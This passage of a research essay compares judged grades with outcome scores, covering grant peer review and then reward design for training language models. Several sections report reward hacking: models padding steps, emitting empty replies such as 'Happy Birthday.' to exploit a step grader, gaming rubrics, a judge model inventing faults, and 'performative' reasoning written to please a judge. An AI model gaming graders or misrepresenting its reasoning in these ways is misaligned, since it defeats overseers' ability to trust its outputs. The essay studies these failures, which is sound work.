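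In the 2025 ARC Prize results, announced that December, none of the top three papers came from the five teams with the highest scores. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, came first on accuracy with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. The best paper was Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, about a very small network that repeatedly revises its own answer. The paper reported about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Second prize went to a method in which a language model learns from its own attempts at writing programs, and third prize to one that solves puzzles without any prior training.

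The effective weight of accuracy depends on how the judges convert a percentage into a grade from 0 to 5. Suppose one entry scores 24% and another 8%. If the judges grade in proportion to the 85% target, the entries get 1.4 and 0.5, and one extra point for novelty outweighs the difference. If they grade in proportion to the best entry, the entries get 5 and 1.7, and the less accurate one needs more than three extra points on other criteria to overtake it. The rules do not specify the conversion, and ARC Prize keeps the grades private, so outsiders cannot calculate which method is closer to the one the judges use.

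For 2026, ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* kept the six criteria and raised the total to $450,000. Of this, $375,000 was a pool that the organisers could award at their discretion to papers scoring above 4.5. Under the rules, a linked entry need not achieve a high score for its paper to be eligible. But if a paper's score is the average of its six grades, it needs more than 27 points in total to qualify for the pool. Full marks on the other five criteria give it 25, so it must also score above 2 for accuracy. The threshold would therefore work partly as a gate on accuracy, even though the formula is an equally weighted sum.

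Under the progress criterion, judges predict a result, and part of that prediction can now be checked. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the results released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The winning solutions are open source, so the organisers could trace which earlier papers they built on and compare that with the progress grades those papers received. They could even hold back some of the prize money until this comparison is made. This would reward ideas that other people found useful, though it would also favour whatever suited the eventual winner.

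### Whether grant panels agree

Grant panels judge a plan before anyone has carried it out, so they score a single application entirely on judged quality, with no weight on its outcome. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, a few assigned reviewers first grade each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses the stronger applications and votes, and NIH converts most of the final scores into percentile ranks.

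For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated this process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real cancer research applications. They found that two reviewers' initial grades for the same application were no more alike than their grades for different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a grade, so part of the disagreement came from how they used the scale. A reviewer's leniency alone could therefore decide whether an application was funded.

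*Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), a related study of the same simulated panels, found that reviewers' grades moved closer together within each panel after discussion, but the panels moved further apart from one another. A funder that saw only one panel would have overestimated how reliable the grades were.

The main objection to the finding that reviewers did not agree is that all 25 applications were good. NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that reliability can fall to zero when a study includes only the best proposals, even if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones across the full range of quality.

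For example, suppose true quality has a variance of 1 among all applications and each reviewer's error has a variance of 2, which gives a reliability of 1/3. If the best applications differ less, with a variance of 0.2, the reliability among them is 0.2/2.2 = 0.09, and a study of 25 applications could easily fail to distinguish that from zero. But the objection doesn't help funders much, because they have to choose between the best applications. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 among them would take 30 reviewers per application, by the averaging formula used earlier.

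In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied the scores that Australian panel members gave to 2,705 health research proposals, covering a full range of applications. They repeatedly resampled the scores to see how often each proposal would have won funding. About 9% always won, 61% never did, and 29% won in only some samples. That last group included more than half of the proposals that had actually been funded. The panels were fairly consistent about which proposals to reject but much less consistent about which to fund.

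### Whether panel scores predict results

Agreement between reviewers would matter less if their average score still predicted good research. Li and Agha (2015) tested this in *Big names or big ideas* with more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications and grants, institution and career stage. This suggests that reviewers learn something from the proposal that they could not learn from the applicant's past results.

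Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) disagreed about what this means for funders. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, they reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had ranked in the top 20%, and found that percentile scores poorly predicted which of them would be more productive. They chose this range because NIH had become far more selective since the 1980s, so panels now had to make fine distinctions among strong applications.

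Both findings can be true. Suppose citations vary so much that a grant one standard deviation above the typical one, on a logarithmic scale, gets 3.3 times as many. If two grants' panel scores differ by one standard deviation, the better-scored grant can expect about 18% more citations (1/0.85), but it would get more than the other only about 54% of the time. Over 100,000 grants, that advantage is easy to detect and adds up to a lot of research, but a panel using scores to choose between two applications would do barely better than chance.

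In a separate article from the same year, Fang and Casadevall proposed a modified lottery, in which reviewers screen out weak applications and chance decides among the rest. This suits the Australian panels, which were better at finding weak applications than at ranking good ones, as the GPT-4o composite described earlier was with rationales. But it would ignore any information the scores contain about the best applications. A compromise is to give better-scored applications more tickets, just as Witkowski and colleagues' lottery gives better forecasters a higher chance of winning.

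Neither study could measure what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. A study of funded grants therefore misses most of the value of review panels if they are good at rejecting poor proposals, and most of the harm if they reject brilliant but odd ones. Citations are also an imperfect outcome score, since researchers in large fields collect more of them and the scientists who review applications also help decide which papers get cited.

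### Novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on whether panels penalise unusual ideas. A medical school invited short research proposals on an endocrine disease. The researchers randomly assigned 150 of them to 142 expert reviewers, giving each reviewer 15, and hid the applicants' names. They measured each proposal's novelty by how many pairs of the medical keywords describing it had never appeared together in earlier literature.

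Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. An earlier version of the paper estimated the penalty at 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty. That is modest for most proposals, but funders often support only the top 10% or 20%, so a few points can decide whether a proposal is funded. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they noticed more flaws.

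The random assignment makes it unlikely that novel proposals were assigned to stricter reviewers, but it doesn't show that the penalty was a mistake. Novel projects may fail more often, or their applicants may explain them less well. Proving a bias would require funding proposals at all levels of novelty and comparing how the projects turned out, and the experiment had no project results to compare.

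Some evidence also suggests that reviewers like novelty once they can see that it has worked. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that more novel papers were, if anything, more likely to be accepted. Journal reviewers can read the results that grant reviewers have to imagine, so the two findings are compatible if reviewers dislike the risk in a new idea more than its newness. Authors may also hold back novel projects that failed, which would make the submitted ones look better.

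Early results can carry the same bias against novel work, so paying for results may not avoid the problem. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that highly novel papers were more likely to become major successes in the long run, but took longer to gather citations and appeared in less prestigious journals. An outcome score based on two or three years of citations would therefore undervalue them too. Because panel grades err in the same direction, no choice of w could correct the bias in a blend of the two.

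### Past results in new grades

A new grant proposal has no outcome yet, but the outcomes of earlier grants influence its grade. NIH reviewers have long considered the investigator's record alongside the plan, and for renewals they also consider what the previous grant achieved. Over a career, a scientist's reward therefore blends judgment with outcomes, because a panel judges each plan and the plan's results raise or lower the grade of the next one. Nobody states how much weight past results get, and the weight can differ between reviewers.

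Using a track record makes sense if past work is evidence of ability. Reviewers also often know more about applicants in their own field. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers were better informed about work related to their own, but biased in its favour. Excluding those reviewers would reduce the bias but lose their knowledge.

Relying on past success is a problem because it includes luck, and because winning one grant helps an applicant build the record that wins the next. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) measured the second effect in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, using a Dutch programme for young researchers. They compared applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, whose review scores were almost identical. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding.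 Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied less often for later grants.

Since the two groups were similar at the start, the later gap is mostly an effect of the first decision. The winners may have used the money to do more research, which would be a real difference in results. But a reviewer who treats their longer record as evidence of greater ability counts the original luck again. This is the leak described earlier, but it happens over years rather than within one contest.

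In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points, but the near-miss applicants who stayed went on to publish papers with more impact, on average, than the narrow winners did. Some of this difference arose because less committed applicants left, though the researchers concluded that this could not explain all of it. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who marked down the remaining near-miss applicants for their thinner funding record would have penalized the group whose later papers had more impact on average.

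NIH changed its rules in January 2025 to limit the influence of reputation. Reviewers now give numerical grades for the importance of the research and for its rigor and feasibility. They no longer grade the applicant's expertise and resources separately, and only record whether these are adequate for the project. This turns part of the track record into a threshold, so a famous applicant should gain nothing over a competent one. But expertise still counts towards the overall score, and reviewers still see applicants' names.

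### Judging scientists over longer periods

A funder that judges results too soon can discourage people from trying anything new. Suppose a familiar line of research yields 50 units of value a year. A new line has a 20% chance of yielding 150 a year and otherwise yields nothing. If it fails, the scientist returns to the familiar line after one year. In the first year, the new line has an expected value of only 30, compared with 50 for the familiar line. Over five years, its expected value is 0.2 × 750 + 0.8 × 200 = 310, compared with 250. But if the funder withdraws support after a failed first year, the new line's expected value falls to 0.2 × 750 = 150, so a sensible scientist stays with the familiar line.

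The economist Gustavo Manso formalized this argument and concluded that the best incentives for exploration tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. *Incentives and creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect in practice by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funds people instead of projects. It appointed investigators for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review, and phased out support for those it did not renew. NIH project grants typically lasted three to five years, were tied to a specific plan, and could end abruptly if a renewal failed.

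The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but mostly relied on NIH grants. The researchers weighted the comparison group so that its earlier publications and other characteristics resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. The theory predicts more successes and more failures if people take greater risks.

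This comparison is observational, and the main worry is how HHMI selected its scientists. Its selectors tried to choose people who were about to do exceptional work, and may have noticed promise that publication records do not capture. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured. Prestige seems a smaller concern. In a later study, *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that an HHMI appointment led to only a small and brief increase in citations to papers the scientist had already published.

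HHMI also gave its investigators more money, more freedom to change direction and a longer horizon than NIH did, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. Panels of judges, rather than an outcome score, still decided which HHMI investigators stayed, but they looked at a body of finished work and forgave a slow start. The comparison therefore supports judging results later and more patiently, but it does not provide an estimate of how much weight a funder should put on results as opposed to plans. Separating the two would take an experiment, lasting most of a decade, that randomly assigned similar scientists with the same budget to early or late review.

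## Training language models on reasoning grades and correct answers

Developers can train copies of one language model with different rewards and test them all on the same problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first comprehensive comparison of this kind for reasoning in ordinary language. The study used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

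### Human step labels and final answers

Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems that a model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one false step in the model's reasoning. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out six masks a day, falsely wrote that there are two days in a day, then doubled the six and gave the correct answer of 12.

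People also labelled training data by comparing each model-written solution with a reference solution and marking the first major mistake. The researchers used the resulting 9,856 labelled steps, from 1,560 solutions, to train a process reward model. They trained a second reward model only on whether each solution's final answer was correct.

For each test problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and a program chose one by majority vote or with help from a grader. These are some of the results:

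| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
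| Human-written solutions, then step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers alone got almost as many problems right as models trained on full solutions, but more of their correct answers relied on false steps. Surprisingly, a grader trained on final answers did nearly as well as one trained on human step labels. Its grades matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a grader can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a false step rarely leads to the right number.

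The trace figures are noisy. Annotators checked 200 problems per model and often disagreed, so the 3.4% in the table could be as low as 0% if both had to find an error, or as high as 6.8% if one was enough. The last two rows are therefore effectively tied.

The graders in this comparison picked out good solutions or steps for the models to learn from, much like the filters described earlier, so no model received a blended reward that summed two scores.

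Later researchers collected more human labels. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found the grader trained on step labels much more reliable in mathematics, but left open whether this would hold in other fields. Others then replaced human labels with automatic ones, as Math-Shepherd did (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Automatic labels are cheaper but often worse.

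Step graders have also proved more useful for choosing between finished answers than for training. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, they often beat graders of whole answers at selection, but in reinforcement learning, rewarding outcomes can work better, and using step graders may lead to severe reward hacking. The difference makes sense, because the finished answers were not written to score well with the grader.

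### Why DeepSeek left graders out

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided this problem by not grading the reasoning of its R1-Zero model. The reward gave equal weight to a score for the correct answer and a score for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, and added the two. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

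DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early on, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why they gave up on them. General reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The researchers concluded that using a model as the grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that keeping up with the hacks requires retraining the grader, which takes computing power and complicates the rest of the training process. They also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning might stop the model from discovering better methods.

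This was one company's experience with the graders it had in 2024 or so, and "inevitably" is too strong for what a failed attempt can establish. Rewarding answers alone also had drawbacks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The result is a blended reward, but its judge only counts words and does not measure the quality of the reasoning. The added reward slightly reduced performance, and DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

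R1's later training included learned reward models for general requests such as writing. The helpfulness model received only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### What rewarding answers leaves undone

Readable reasoning can still be useless to a reader or irrelevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured both faults before and after training with outcome rewards. They used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a set of automatically scored puzzles, and reported their main results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

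The first metric, causal importance, measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. A program cuts the reasoning off at successive points and makes the model answer immediately. It then compares the probability of the model's original answer at each point with the probability after the full text, and averages the differences. The score is near zero if the model gives its answer a high probability before writing any reasoning.

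The second measure, sufficiency, uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and the judge then works out an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing, but a low score is strong evidence that the reasoning is vague.

Training on outcomes improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Accuracy gains correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but not significantly with causal importance (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

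The likely reason is that many of these puzzles do not need written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, this copy was on average about 5 points more accurate than the one that wrote out its reasoning. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning copy was 18 points more accurate. An outcome reward therefore shapes the reasoning when the model needs it to get the answer, and otherwise lets it degrade into filler.

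The first of two remedies Yu and colleagues tested was to show the model good examples before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write explanations as if for a student. Without examples, the model finished with causal importance of about 0.05, sufficiency below 0.1 and accuracy around 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. With 512, sufficiency reached about 0.75. Accuracy rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

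The second remedy was a blended reward, which added either sufficiency or causal importance to the answer score. Of the weights tried, adding the extra score at full strength (w = 0.5 in the notation used here) worked best. The reasoning became clearer and mattered more to the answer, while accuracy stayed about the same as when training on outcomes alone.

Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the researchers rewarded the same quantity that they measured. Rewarding one measure also generally raised the other, which is better evidence. The researchers also checked whether the model was copying the question into its reasoning so that the judge no longer needed to see it. Sufficiency still improved when they deleted paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. But the extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero, since it gives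 the model no information about how to solve them.

### How adding up step grades goes wrong

Sufficiency is a single score for a whole response, so a model gains nothing by writing more steps. Training with a process reward model usually credits each step with the sum of the grades from that step onwards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models.

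Suppose the reward is the sum of the step grades, and every sound step is graded 0.9. A correct three-step solution then scores 2.7, and the same solution padded to ten steps scores 9. A solution with ten sound steps and one fatal error graded −0.7 scores 8.3, which is also higher than the short correct solution. If the reward is the lowest step grade instead, both correct solutions score 0.9 and the faulty one scores −0.7.

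The sum can also reward a model for stopping early. Cheng and colleagues give a real example from training, a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number. The first three steps are planning and the rest are the attempted solution, which goes wrong at step 5. The grader did its job well and gave negative grades to the incorrect steps:

| Step | Grade | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum rule |
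|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps much more likely and every step of the solution less likely. The model therefore learns to plan without ever solving anything, even though the grader made no mistake. The three planning steps alone total 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt.

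The last column uses a softened version of the minimum. The program multiplies each grade r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so low grades count for more, and adds up the results as before. As T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. The table uses T = 1, while the researchers used T = 0.1 in training. With this weighting, every step of the failed attempt becomes less likely, and the first wrong step drops the most. A reward for the final answer would also make the whole attempt less likely, but it wouldn't indicate where the error was.

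In the experiments, adding up the grades ruined training within 25 steps. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum rule, training on the grader alone stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one test, it reached the same accuracy as training on correct answers in about 30% as many steps.

Around step 270, however, the model trained only on the grader began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The grader reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high grade even when no solution follows. The minimum rule stops padding from raising the reward, but it cannot prevent this failure because an answer with no content has no bad steps to lower the minimum. In the example above, the three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, while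 the complete attempt has a minimum of −0.70.

Subtracting an average reward per step from each step's grade caused another failure. Responses with many steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write one very long step, which also defeats the purpose of grading steps separately.

### Grades, answers or both

Cheng and colleagues also compared the three kinds of reward on the same problems, using the minimum rule for the step grades. The judge was a model that had learned from PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. The outcome-only copy used known answers to all of the roughly 8,000 training problems. The blended copy used step grades for every problem but known answers for only a tenth of them. The figures are average accuracy on the five tests:

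| Model | Before training | Judged score only | Outcome score only | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The blend performed best for all three models, and the occasional known answer was enough to prevent the empty replies. In the weighted-sum comparisons described earlier, by contrast, adding step grades to an outcome score usually made results worse. The way step grades are combined may therefore matter as much as their weight.

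The largest gain, a 5-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from one test of 40 problems, on which the blended copy scored 82.5% and the outcome-only copy scored 60%. The blended copy's average lead on the other four tests was only 0.6 points, compared with about 3.5 points for the other two models. The researchers also reported results from each copy's best saved version, which tends to overstate the performance of runs whose scores fluctuate a lot.

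Even the blended reward failed when the step rewards were doubled. Qwen2.5-7B trained normally until step 361, then began to produce long, repetitive answers that were still correct. The answer checker accepted them, the step grader had not learned to penalise repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Scoring the repetitive answers as wrong did not help much, because the model then repeated itself in ways the detector missed.

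### Rubrics written by models

Much recent work replaces the step grader with an LLM judge and a separate rubric for each problem. Since people cannot write tens of thousands of rubrics, models usually write them too. For *AutoRubric* (2025), a model compared several correct solutions to the same problem and listed the steps they shared. The reward was a weighted sum of one score for the answer and another for covering those steps. The rationale is that a step found in every correct solution is probably necessary, while one found in a single solution may be an accident. But a sound solution that takes an unusual route would lose marks.

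A model can improve by training on rubric grades alone. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model's accuracy rose steadily when it was trained only on grades based on rubrics it had proposed itself, with no reward for right answers. A second copy received random grades between 0 and 1, and its accuracy did not improve and at times dropped suddenly. This rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning would have helped whatever the grades were. But Cheng and colleagues' training on judged grades alone also went well for more than 200 steps before it failed, so early gains do not show that the grades are safe to use for longer.

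*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared several weights for the rubric score in training on questions about recordings, again with a model as the judge. Every blend beat the outcome-only reward. Accuracy rose with the rubric's weight up to 0.5, then fell as training increasingly favored meeting the criteria over answering correctly. Under some settings, the trained model also wrote overlong reasoning to meet more of the criteria. The best weight may be specific to this task, where a rubric can check whether the reasoning refers to sounds that are in the recording.

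*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that rubrics tend to reward self-correction and re-checking, so a model can raise its score by adding more of each without improving the answer. A single rubric score for the whole response also reinforces its good and bad steps equally. The proposed method gives each step its own reward. It normalises the rubric and accuracy rewards separately, then limits how far the rubric can adjust the accuracy reward.

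The gate described earlier, which rewards reasoning only when the answer is right, is a common defence against such tricks. *LongTraceRL* (2026) used one to train a model to answer questions from long collections of documents. The rubric gave credit for mentioning people, places and other entities on the path to the answer. If wrong answers could earn this credit too, the model might simply list every name in the documents. With the gate, a list earns credit only if the answer is also right, but the model can still add a long list of names to an answer it already knows.

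*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) does the reverse and considers the reasoning only when a result is wrong. A response gets full marks if its final answer and all its intermediate results match the reference, whatever method the model used. Otherwise, the judge also checks for valid logic and the essential steps, so a near miss earns partial credit. This prevents the judge from marking down correct but unusual solutions. A lucky guess also gets full marks, but only if the model guesses the intermediate results as well. The method accepts lucky guesses as the smaller problem, whereas a gate is designed mainly to avoid rewarding wrong answers.

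### Grading proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof has no final number to check, so a judge has to decide whether it is correct. In late 2025, DeepSeek therefore returned to the learned graders it had avoided for R1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write proofs and a second to judge them. Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the judge learned to predict their grades.

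The first version of the judge could earn the full reward for giving a bad proof a 0 even if it invented the faults it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model to check whether each reported fault was real and justified the grade. After they multiplied the judge's reward by this model's score, the average quality of the judge's criticisms, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

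The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

R = F × (0.76 × P + 0.24 × A)

F is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise. P is the judge's grade for the proof. A is the score for the self-assessment, which is 1 minus the distance between the model's own grade and the judge's, multiplied by a score for the quality of the comments. If the format is right and the comments are flawless, the possible rewards include:

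| Judge's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets some reward for admitting that its proof is flawed but much more for fixing it, so its best strategy is to look for faults and repair them before finishing. Before this training, the model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the judge could easily find errors.

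The self-assessment score is based on the absolute difference between the predicted and actual grades, which encourages exaggeration, as it would in forecasting. If a model estimates that its proof has a 70% chance of earning a 1 and a 30% chance of earning a 0, it maximizes its expected score by predicting a 1. A proper scoring rule would reward it for reporting 70%, which would be more informative to a reader.

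DeepSeek also did the retraining that it had previously avoided. As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the researchers regularly retrained the judge on new proofs. They ran the judge many times on each proof and used the checking model to confirm the faults it found. Confirmed faults determined the proof's grade, and a proof with no confirmed faults received a 1. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human graders, and spot checks showed that its grades agreed well with those of experts.

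Human experts graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. These scores show that a model can learn a great deal from a judge that keeps improving. How much the self-assessment contributed is unclear, because the system also used extensive search at test time. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

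The whole reward for a proof is a judged score, because only the judge establishes whether the proof is right. The method works because experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and faults can usually be found in the text. A judge has much less to check in a forecast rationale.

### Forecasting models trained on outcomes

In most published work on training language models to forecast, the reward depends only on the forecast, not the reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives a name or other short answer and the probability that the answer is right. A language model checks whether the answer matches what happened but does not grade the reasoning.

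The questions are open-ended partly to reduce lucky guesses, since guessing the name of a prime minister is much harder than guessing yes or no. Lucky guesses are one of the main reasons for adding a judge to grade reasoning, and open-ended questions address that problem without one.

The reward combines two outcome scores. The first is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is a version of the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated probability of being right. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model's probabilities less reliable, since they didn't affect the reward. Rewarding only the Brier version made the model explore less on hard questions.

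A short calculation suggests why. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, its expected Brier reward is p². For an answer with a 5% chance, this is 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 it would get for any answer with a stated probability of zero. Adding 1 point for a right answer raises the expected reward to 0.0525, which gives the model a reason to look for a good guess. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so reporting p honestly still maximizes the expected reward. After training with the combined reward, the small model was competitive with much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration.

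The choice of scoring rule can affect the reasoning even when nobody grades it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The copies differed only in the scoring rule. All five are proper scoring rules, but they penalise errors differently. The log rule, for example, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so it punishes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. One of the two beta rules puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and the other on errors near 50%. These are the results on 965 new questions:

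| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rules improved the forecasts. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of these events that happened, would score 0.204. The differences between the trained copies are small, and the main comparison used only one training run per rule, so the ranking could change if the experiment were repeated.

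The copies differed much more in response length. The copy with the longest responses averaged about seven times as many tokens (word fragments) as the one with the shortest, and it had the worst Brier score of the five. A judge who favours long rationales would therefore have ranked the least accurate trained model first. Turtel and colleagues gave no reward for reasoning, so the variation in length must come from the scoring rules or from chance during training.

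Another way to reduce the noise in outcomes is to replace them with market prices. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 to test how much noise affects learning. One copy of a small model learned from the true answers. For another copy, a program replaced each answer with a random 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100, to imitate an event that either happens or doesn't. The second copy learned almost as well as the first in one run, but in another it did little better than a copy that had learned only the answer format. Levy then trained models to match the prices of 512 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Levy rewarded only the format and the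 forecast, and the test measured agreement with the market, not accuracy about events.

The forecasting model that Chai and colleagues trained on blind grades, described earlier, is an exception to this pattern, although its reward had no outcome score. Xu and colleagues mention TFRBench, a benchmark that evaluates the reasoning of forecasting agents but is not meant for training them. Chai's results cannot be compared with those of Turtel and colleagues because the two studies used different starting models and questions. A direct test would add blind grades to Turtel's experiment at several weights, with several training runs for each. It would also need to control for length, which differed sevenfold between scoring rules even without the grades.

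## Reasoning written for the judge

A forecaster who knows that a judge will read their rationale can respond in several ways. Suppose they give a central bank a 70% chance of raising interest rates by June, mainly because that is the probability on a prediction market. They could explain this clearly, naming the market and saying why they trust it. They could add decoration. After settling on 70%, they might look up how often the bank has raised rates before and add a paragraph about it, because the rubric gives marks for base rates. Or they could use substitution, leaving out the market and writing that the base rate led them to 70%.

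A clear explanation makes real reasoning easier to follow, so a judge is right to reward it. Decoration and substitution are performative reasoning. Judges often cannot tell the difference by reading, because the same paragraph about base rates could be the real basis of one forecaster's number and decoration beside another's. Telling them apart takes an experiment, in which a researcher changes one thing and watches what else changes:

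| Change | Clear explanation | Decoration | Substitution |
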